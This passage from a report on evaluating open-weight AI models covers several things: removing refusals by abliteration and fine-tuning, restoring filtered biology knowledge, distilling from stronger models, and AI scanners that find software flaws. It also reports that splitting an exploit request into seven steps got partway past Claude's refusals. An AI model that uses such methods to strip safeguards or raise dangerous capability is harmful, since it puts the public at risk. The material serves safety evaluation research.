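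The company also doubts that every dangerous capability emerges by itself as models become more intelligent. It suggests that much of the relevant biology knowledge comes from particular documents, which a developer could leave out of the training data. If so, developers could get some warning of unplanned biology skills by examining that data, but less warning of hacking skills, because a model can get far in hacking through general programming ability. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini suggests that halving the biology data is not enough.

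### Apertus 1.5 without its refusals

Apertus is a public Swiss project led by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. It publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, which comes in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The team assumed from the start that users would remove the refusals. It therefore made "abliterated" copies of each model it was considering for release. Abliteration finds the direction in a model's internal activations that leads to a refusal and removes it, which is much cheaper than reinforcement learning. The team tested these copies by hand and gave them to outside evaluators:

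- Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection, examined skills relevant to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- The Cyber-Defence Campus, part of the defence ministry, assessed the overall risk.
- Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a private company, assessed skill at cyberattacks.

The team's own testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. A single serious finding could have stopped the release.

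Xu and colleagues also published standard scores for the ordinary versions. The middle column below shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that each model answered correctly. The right-hand column shows the share of harmful requests it complied with, including requests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Harmful requests that succeeded |
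|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 53.5% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | 54.9% | 31.9% |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 45.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The new versions contain slightly more knowledge than the old ones and refuse more often. A developer who looked only at refusals would have reported that safety had improved, even though anyone who removes the refusals gets a model with somewhat more knowledge. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability.

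In the manual tests, the abliterated copies wrote realistic-looking recipes for weapons. According to the team, none contained enough information to build the weapon at home or added anything to what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found that the models were of limited use for attacks and well behind other common open-weight models. It also found that they did not follow output formats reliably enough for an attacker to automate their use.

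These tests had large gaps, most of which Xu and colleagues state openly. For the manual weapons test, the team assumed a moderately skilled person working at home and excluded biological and nuclear weapons on the grounds that making them requires special equipment or materials. The team considers such tests important for leading models but not a priority for a model of this size. That reasoning is stronger for nuclear weapons than for biology, where OpenAI found gpt-oss most capable. Spiez Laboratory's remit included biology, but its findings appear only as part of the overall verdict. The team keeps its detailed test criteria private because they could help an attacker, and offers the review report on request.

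The technical report also lists smaller omissions. The team did not finish adding a test of how people relate to the model, and it did not test financial, legal or electoral advice.

The more serious gap for an open-weight release is in agentic work. Xu and colleagues did not design the training for it, left tool use out of the reinforcement learning and did not test tasks that need tools over several turns. Wallace and colleagues could argue that gpt-oss had little left to gain because it had already had so much training. Apertus has had far less of this training, so others may be able to improve it more by fine-tuning. In particular, it seems that fine-tuning could make its formatting more reliable, but the team tested copies with refusals removed, not copies trained for attacks. For now, the model's low starting capability and the availability of stronger open models limit the danger.

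A wrong setting can easily make a test understate an agent's ability. About a month before release, the team let some 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations try the models for ordinary use. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a wrong setting in the 70-billion-parameter version made the model keep generating text after calling a tool and invent the tool's result. An evaluator testing hacking skill with that setting would have recorded failures that a corrected file could fix.

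### The list of domains and the date of the test

Malicious fine-tuning is a strong test when a developer already suspects that a model is dangerous in a particular domain. OpenAI's team had a large budget and better training methods than almost any attacker, much like the "bounding adversary" in the Redwood Research essay. If the team could not get gpt-oss to attack a simulated network in the summer of 2025, a criminal group with the same tools and a few million dollars probably could not have either. A test that only prompted the model or removed its refusals would have supported a much weaker conclusion.

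These studies cover few domains because each new one is expensive to add, requiring expert data, an environment for the model to practise in and a reliable way to score the results. As in the earlier Bayes example, a more sensitive test of familiar domains adds little reassurance if much of the danger is in other domains. Tern's developer could spend a million dollars fine-tuning the model for web attacks and still miss its skill with controllers.

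Making a version of the model without refusals takes far fewer resources than worst-case fine-tuning, and the developer can run that version through hundreds of tests and automated searches for new skills. The developer could then do worst-case fine-tuning in any domain with a surprisingly good score. This would not catch a skill as narrow and well hidden as Oak's in the auditing game, but a skill that nobody has tried to hide should be easier to find.

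The date of the test is a harder limitation to overcome, because an attacker's budget will buy more as methods improve. If training became twice as efficient each year, $1 million would buy in three years what $8 million buys today. Better teacher models will also become available. In 2025 OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and saw no gain, but anyone who repeats the attempt can use a newer model's solutions to harder problems. Developers already train on other models' output. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling.

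Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High. They suggest research on weights that resist training for certain tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. People outside OpenAI have the gpt-oss weights, so they can repeat the fine-tuning with later methods.

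## How much capability others restore or add after release

People who download a model can make it more dangerous by removing its refusals, teaching it new skills, or supplying knowledge that the developer left out of the training data. Researchers have measured the effects of all three by comparing models' scores before and after each change. The effects vary greatly from one skill to another, which makes it hard for a developer to decide how much added capability to allow for.

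### Removing refusals from small and large models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* calculates a model's effective danger by multiplying its readiness to answer dangerous questions by its ability to answer harmless ones. It applies this measure to two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). The researchers measured readiness with 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and ability with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. To keep refusals from affecting the ability score, they counted whichever of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have written a refusal.

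Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Removing the refusals raised compliance to as much as 95%. It hardly changed the models' ability scores, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both complied 95% of the time, their scores for effective danger would be 52% and 81%. That comparison understates the difference in knowledge, because guessing alone earns 25% on a test with four choices. The smallest model's ability score is about 30 points above chance, and the largest model's is about 60 points above.

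With the refusals in place, the effective danger score stayed below 5% for most of the Llama models. A developer who tested only the finished versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more readily to begin with, as it did in the Apertus team's tests. The Qwen models showed the same growing gap between the versions with and without refusals.

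How someone removes a model's refusals also affects the quality of its answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in the larger models. Abliteration, the cheaper method that the Apertus team used, left quality almost unchanged. The damage did not show up in multiple-choice scores. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to make a helpful-only version could therefore damage it without noticing and underestimate how capable it would be if users abliterated it instead.

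The evidence covers only two model families, and both had ordinary refusal training rather than safeguards designed to survive tampering. The researchers also lacked the hardware to treat the 405-billion-parameter model like the others, so they fine-tuned a compressed version and could not abliterate it.

### Gains measured in training compute

Removing refusals reveals skill that a model already has. Other changes make it better at a task, and these are hard to compare because a gain of ten points can mean different things on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra computing power that developers would have needed in the original training to achieve the same score. The calculation has four steps:

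1. Train a model with an amount of computing power, C, and measure its score.
2. Apply the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate the amount of computing power, C′, that would have produced the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. After the fine-tuning, it did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power. On another set of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model trained with seven times as much computing power, so the gain there was at least sevenfold.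 The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training.

Davidson and colleagues applied this calculation to published results for many other enhancements. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. The same enhancement often helped far more with one skill than with another:

| Enhancement | Large gains | Smaller gains | Cost as a share of original training |
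|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | Over 7× on other question answering | About 0.1% |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67× on mathematics | About 5× on science and engineering | About 10% |
| The same training, plus a vote among many answers | Over 2,000× on mathematics | Over 6× on science and engineering | About 10% |
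| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900× at following instructions | None on many language tests | About 0.3% |

Voting made a large difference in mathematics on top of the cleaned text, so measuring each enhancement separately could underestimate their combined effect. Voting also made the model at least 64 times as expensive to run on those problems, but that cost matters much less to one person who needs a single answer than to a company with millions of customers.

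Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any individual figure. Comparing models from different families adds error, because two developers can get different results from the same amount of computing power. The figures also date from 2023, and developers now build tool use and instruction-following into models before release. A good test today therefore already covers much of what the table lists as a later gain. The table is more useful for showing how unevenly an enhancement can affect different skills.

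Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* provides a newer estimate. Reasoning models receive extra training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first one, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI plotted the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute and extended the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the original training compute.

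About 10% of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Reasoning hardly helped with writing fiction or identifying where a photograph was taken. It helped most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. If this pattern holds for dangerous skills, open-weight developers should expect larger later gains in hacking than in biology. But most benchmarks have easily checked answers, so Epoch AI's sample probably makes the gains look more widespread than they are. Epoch AI also had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

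### One thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how little outsiders needed to add capability to an open-weight model, without any advantages that only OpenAI may have had. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at the $2 an hour used earlier for gpt-oss.

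They also made the model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait" instead, which often led it to recheck its work. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly at each stage.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
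| MATH500, a broader set of competition problems | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

The AIME gain looks by far the largest, partly because the model already solved most of MATH500 and had little room to improve there. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. Together, the two changes removed 41% of the model's errors on AIME, 56% on MATH500 and 21% on the science questions, where the model improved least by both measures.

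Muennighoff and colleagues let the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored lower than the fine-tuned version. An evaluator who used this method before release would still have greatly underestimated how well the model could do in mathematics.

The choice of training questions mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Training on all 59,000 added little, while training on 1,000 chosen at random, or by only one of those criteria, gave much worse results on AIME. Only about 54% of the solutions they used were correct, so the model seems to have learned how to approach problems more than particular facts, and it may already have had much of the ability before this training. In the password-lock experiments, however, training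 on a weak model's wrong answers often left most of the skill hidden. A strong model's mistakes may do less harm because the reasoning around them is still useful.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to 17 correct answers instead of 8. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that models using extra computing power to answer questions scored substantially lower on the newly released 2025 AIME than on earlier ones. This suggests that the methods were partly fitted to the older problems, which is a reason to discount scores on them. On the other hand, people can train on far more than 1,000 solutions. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024.

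### Learning from stronger models

The worked solutions came from a hosted model, so what users can add to open weights depends partly on what other companies release later. The skill in that case was harmless, but *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for a dangerous skill. Training open models on a stronger model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between them and an unrestricted leading model. The share was larger when the stronger model was more capable.

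Suppose Tern scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill and the best hosted model, without its safeguards, scores 70%. Recovering 40% of the gap would bring Tern to 40%. If a hosted model scoring 90% appears two years later, recovering the same share would bring Tern to 48%, even though nobody has changed Tern's weights in the meantime. The share might also rise, because the new teacher would be stronger.

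Refusals on the hosted model offer limited protection here because they block dangerous answers, and the outputs in this study were harmless. The company that runs the hosted model may be able to limit how much of its output people collect, but the developer of the open model cannot.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a skill by removing the relevant text before training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on a full collection of text and the others on versions without documents related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one version of a hazardous biology test.

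O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and 300 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Developers had previously relied on defences added after the main training, which other researchers could undo within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not improve their hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the stronger earlier defences.

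Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with a summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

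Tern's developer could likewise remove every manual for industrial controllers from the training data. The finished model would know little about these controllers, but a user could paste the manual for a pump controller into the prompt. If Tern is good at reading code and spotting faults, the filter would have removed only knowledge of the controllers, which is the easiest part of the skill to replace. An evaluator who tests Tern without the manual would measure what it remembers and miss much of what it can do.

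O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run of this length would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good data would be the real obstacle. They note that the harmless biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000, although that project also covered other subjects and produced the test questions. The protection would be weaker in fields where someone has already collected and published the data.

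### Does filtering hold up better in larger models?

Several studies have used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters to compare a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes only the medical words and phrases within them. They measured the lost capability in training compute, much like compute-equivalent gain in reverse. With the word-and-phrase filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With the document filter, the fraction was about 1/30. By this measure, both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

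*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind on the removed skills, while the difference on other skills stayed small. This is encouraging for developers of larger models, but a filter that removes more skill is not necessarily harder to undo.

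*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. At 1 billion parameters, it needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and slightly less than the smallest model tested needed. The paper then tested a stronger defence, which followed every 50 steps of normal training with one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the amount needed to about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as much. The same defence only tripled the amount for the smallest model, so the resistance it added grew with model size. But 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in the larger model's original training.

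The token counts, 100,000 here and 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, probably differ largely because the teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict the text of medical papers, and a model can learn how such papers are written before it learns the facts in them. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about hazardous biology. Developers who report how much fine-tuning a filter withstood therefore need to specify the skill, the training text and when the skill counts as restored.

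Filtering may also work poorly for some skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. They found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour, which requires no special knowledge. Hacking may be hard to filter too, because a coding model like Tern needs much of the same knowledge to write code. Partial filtering may achieve little even in biology, as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested.

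### Protein and genome models

Biologists also use specialised models trained on protein or DNA sequences. Developers usually publish the weights of these models and rely mainly on filtering the training data as a safeguard. The models are small compared with leading language models and much of the data is public, so computing power and data are smaller obstacles to restoring the filtered capabilities than they might be for a language model.

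Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. To measure how much skill the filter removed, they trained some versions on all the data and others without viral proteins. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, they compared how much models improved from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

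Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. But they trained only one model of each kind, and they measured how well the models predict protein properties, which is very different from measuring whether someone could use them to cause harm.

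Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers filtered its training data to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) examined whether fine-tuning could undo this. Maiwald and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved some of the capabilities the filter was meant to limit. They add that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. As a result, researchers can't tell how much of the lost capability fine-tuning restored.

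Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, compared Evo 2 with a different, unfiltered model. They measured how well Evo 2's predictions about mutations in human viruses matched laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the unfiltered model's. It quickly restored the ability to model viral sequences for species closely related to those in the fine-tuning data, but worked poorly or not at all for more distant groups.

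Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal activations contained useful information about these viruses before any fine-tuning. Predictions based on the activations scored 0.159 on a large part of the same data. An evaluator who looked only at the model's normal output would have concluded that the filter had removed almost all of this information. The skill was still weak, and Wei and colleagues do not consider it readily usable for harm.

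GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering training data slows or deters people who want to misuse an open-weight biological model but does not block them, at least when the data are public. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluations before release should therefore allow for what a model could gain from additional data. The developer is well placed to measure this because it still has the text or sequences it filtered out. But outsiders may hold private data that the developer has never seen and cannot include in a test.

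### Filters, margins and skills that nobody listed

A filter needs a definition of what to remove, so it protects only against dangers that someone has thought of. The people who write that definition often also decide which dangers to test. If they have not thought of industrial controllers, the filter will leave the controller manuals in Tern's training data, and no evaluator will check what Tern learned from them.

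For domains that developers do test, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one believed to be dangerous. The difficulty is choosing its size. Suppose the danger threshold is 50% on each of two tests, and Tern scores 30% on both. Tern's developer has smaller versions of the model and can see how quickly each score rises with training compute. On the first test it rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase, and on the second by 5 points. Under those assumptions, later enhancements would have these effects:

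| Later gain, in training compute | Score on the first test | Score on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 40% | 35% |
| 100× | 50% | 40% |
| 2,000× | 63% | 47% |

A 10-point buffer would cover a typical gain from reasoning training on either test. It would be far too small for the first skill if that skill improved as much as mathematics did in the 2023 estimates. A 33-point buffer would cover that gain, but it would require precautions for any model that scored above 17%, including many that will never become dangerous at the second skill. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate for each skill, based on how quickly its score rises and how much similar skills have gained. Both are hard to estimate when the model still scores near zero.

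Published safety policies give little sign that developers estimate how much capability others could restore or add after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 25% for its explanation of how it allows for improvements after training. The developer mentions a safety buffer but doesn't describe which enhancements it tested or how it forecast later ones. It does say that it may test more often or change its alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small, but an open-weight developer has to get the buffer right before release.

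If nobody has tested a skill, the developer has no score to add a buffer to. The skill can still improve, since reasoning training raised results on about 90% of the tests that Epoch AI examined. The s1 training run took only seven chip-hours, so Tern's developer could give the model similar general training before release, then repeat the broad tests it ran on the version without refusals and look for any skill that rose sharply.

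## Capabilities found in weights already public

The fine-tuning experiments measure what outsiders can deliberately add to a published model. People have also found skills in published models without changing the weights. In the best-documented case, a security company reported in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, that the model could spot a serious flaw in a widely used operating system.

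### The FreeBSD flaw

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, one of its main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Mythos Preview had found the flaw and written a working exploit without human help. The flawed code checks the credentials of computers that ask for shared files over a network. It copies each credential into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the length, so an overlong credential overwrites the memory that follows, which an attacker can use to take control of the machine.

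AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tested cheaper models on the same code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reports that he gave eight models the one function that contains the flaw, along with some context about where the function's data came from. All eight spotted the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models.

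On 9 April, after a reader objected that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran both versions of the function three times on most of the models. Every model caught the flaw in every run, but gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also called the repaired code unsafe every time. Only gpt-oss-120b was right about both versions in all its runs. A model that calls everything unsafe will catch every flaw, so the original eight-out-of-eight result was weak evidence for most of the models.

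### A scanner that reads one file at a time

Later that month, Fort, in *System Over Model*, described a simple scanner that AISLE had built and published. It puts each file of a program through three stages:

1. A model reads the file and writes a briefing on what the code does and where data from outside enters it.
2. The model gets the file again with the briefing and looks for flaws. The prompt includes worked examples of common memory errors.
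3. The model re-examines each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the program for relevant text. A final request decides which reports survive.

The scanner treats every file the same way, so it can process many at once. It never runs the code or decides where to look next.

Fort ran six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. He also tried two other flaws, one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and the other a 26-year-old memory error in FreeBSD's networking code. The table shows how many runs gave the right answer.

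| Model | FreeBSD flaw, before repair | FreeBSD flaw, after repair | OpenSSL flaw | 26-year-old FreeBSD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
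| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

When asked directly, gpt-oss-20b called the repaired function unsafe in all three runs. With the scanner, it did not make this mistake, presumably because the triage stage removed the false report. The improvement came from the scanner, a program of about 1,700 lines, with no change to the model's weights.

With only three runs, a model that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. For a model that succeeds twice, the limit is 14%. The scoring for the repaired file was also lenient, since a run counted as correct if it did not report that particular flaw, even if it wrongly reported others. Fort chose the OpenSSL flaw because the models detected it more reliably than the others he tried. Of the 15 OpenSSL flaws AISLE had found in 2025, the scanner reliably caught only a handful, and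 some were missed by every model.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and the FreeBSD flaw became public in 2026, so the model cannot have learned about the flaw from its training data, which is a common worry about such tests.

### The argument over hints

Critics objected that AISLE's first post had given the models too much help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a professional security tester, examines the prompt for another of Anthropic's examples, a subtle 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. AISLE told the models to consider what happens when certain numbers grow so large that they wrap around to the beginning, which is central to the flaw, whereas Anthropic had simply asked Mythos Preview to find a flaw in the program. Even with AISLE's hint, only gpt-oss-120b explained the whole problem.

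The essay also points out that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook case of a kind models have probably seen many times in training. Fort's second post does not claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. There is therefore much better evidence that gpt-oss could find simple flaws without a hint than that it could find subtle ones.

Fort acknowledged in the first post that isolating the function made the results an upper limit on what the models would do in an unaided search, but he argued that a well-designed system narrows the search anyway. The scanner addressed this limitation more fully because it gave the models a whole 1,653-line file and the same general prompts it used for every other file.

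AISLE still chose the file. Fort answers that the scanner handles each file separately, so scanning any folder that contains the flawed file would produce the same report on it. This is a good answer about whether the model can spot the flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice the report among the false alarms from thousands of other files.

Fort ran the scanner on the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, using GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model, instead of gpt-oss. Hundreds of reports survived triage. Fort ranked them by the scanner's confidence and used AI coding assistants to help check the top 30 to 40. Some were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix.

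This scan also found the 26-year-old memory error in the table. Nobody had described that error before, so AISLE could not have written its prompts with the answer in mind. When Fort then ran gpt-oss on the same file, both versions found the error every time. This answers much of the objection about hints, but the error probably suits the method, since a small model had already found it with this scanner. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing how serious the error was.

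### What happened when others tried

Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws in code, got much worse results in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, not including gpt-oss, eight attempts each to find the vulnerability in the whole FreeBSD file. None gave a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the problem in two attempts.

In AISLE's scanner, the same model had caught the flaw in the same file all three times. The scanner's briefing and worked examples probably account for much of the difference. The scoring also differed, as Semgrep gave full credit only if the flaw was the model's main finding, while the scanner can report several suspected flaws in one file. An evaluator who used Semgrep's short prompt before release would have concluded that the model was poor at this task, and a user with AISLE's scanner would soon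 have discovered that it could find the flaw.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw. Both models seemed to miss it. Gemma dismissed the flaw, citing a length check that does not exist in the code. gpt-oss-20b judged the flaw real in one of three triage rounds and was uncertain in the other two, so the scanner dropped the report.

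The misses were partly bad luck. When clearbluejar scanned the flawed file again, Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 further runs. The report from gpt-oss-20b passed triage in 11 of 14 further attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the report would fail triage three times in a row only about 1% of the time.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Gemma's first run produced 30 reports that survived triage. clearbluejar checked them all and found one real bug, which was not the famous flaw. A further stage, in which the same model was asked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut the list from 30 to 5. In a separate test, this stage kept the report of the famous flaw five times out of five. All the work, including failed attempts, cost about $12.

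The third attempt used a different method and an unknown target. On the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, security researcher Niels Provos described a system in which several AI agents take turns investigating a program. One agent reads a shared journal and decides what to do next. Others study the code, suggest a possible flaw and write small programs to check whether it is real. Provos built and tested the system with Anthropic's models, then switched to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without changing anything else.

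GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library and wrote a program that triggered it. Provos had not pointed it to the file or described the flaw. He then used a stronger closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, to assess the flaw's severity. Claude refused to write a full exploit. When Provos split the job into seven steps, it completed two before refusing again, so the hosted model's refusals still had some effect.

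Provos's result is the best evidence of the three that an open-weight model can find an unknown flaw in a whole program, because GLM 5.1 had to choose where to look and then demonstrate that the flaw was real. However, Provos was promoting his own software, and outsiders could not check the result because he withheld the library's name while its maintainers prepared a fix. GLM 5.1 ran on Z.ai's servers, and a smaller open model could not operate the system. Five runs used an average of 27 million tokens each, at a cost comparable to Provos's figure of $30 for Claude Sonnet.

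### Missed, or never tested?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks, and the model did not reach the High threshold even after fine-tuning. AISLE's results come from a different task, reading real source code to find unreported mistakes, so they do not show that OpenAI's scores were wrong.

OpenAI was not unusual in leaving this out. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. One of OpenAI's regular tests, CVE-Bench, uses web applications with real flaws, but OpenAI runs it without giving the model the source code, so a model that is good at reading code could gain nothing from that skill.

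The gpt-oss case therefore mainly involves an untested task in a domain that OpenAI had tested. Tern's skill with industrial controllers is slightly different, because the evaluators had left out the whole domain. A developer who reports a result for "cybersecurity" is making a claim about many tasks, most of which will not have been in the test.

Weak elicitation may also have played a part, since the pre-release study used only basic scaffolds. But everything the scanner needed was available in August 2025, and it doesn't require further training or a stronger model to write solutions. According to Fort, AISLE had been using a more elaborate system to find flaws in real software since mid-2025. OpenAI could have built a similar test from pairs of flawed and repaired files, choosing flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Tern's developer could do the same for controllers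 if the manufacturers made the controllers' code available.

Such a test would probably not have stopped the release. Neither of AISLE's posts shows gpt-oss writing a working exploit. In the first post, Fort gave the models details of FreeBSD's defences and asked how they would attack the flaw. Several described plausible approaches, but he did not run them, and none proposed Mythos Preview's method for delivering an attack too large for the available space. Finding flaws also helps software maintainers, who can use the same scanner. The result is still a concern for testing, because the skill took few resources to demonstrate and had been in the weights since OpenAI published them.

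AISLE, Semgrep and clearbluejar all started from examples in Anthropic's announcement. The timing suggests that they found the skill in weaker models when they did because they had seen it in a leading hosted model and knew what to look for. Developers of open-weight models can also use hosted models as a source of new tasks to test. This helps with the next release but comes too late for weights that are already public.

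### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known late discovery involved a much simpler change, prompting models to write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, but researchers didn't show how much this improves large language models' answers until 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Its score on a harder set rose from 10% to 41%.

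Nobody retrained the model between the two scores. An evaluator who asked only for final answers would have greatly underestimated it, even after thousands of questions. AISLE's scanner helps with one kind of task, but step-by-step prompting improved performance on many kinds of reasoning at once. One such discovery can mean that earlier tests underestimated a whole generation of models.

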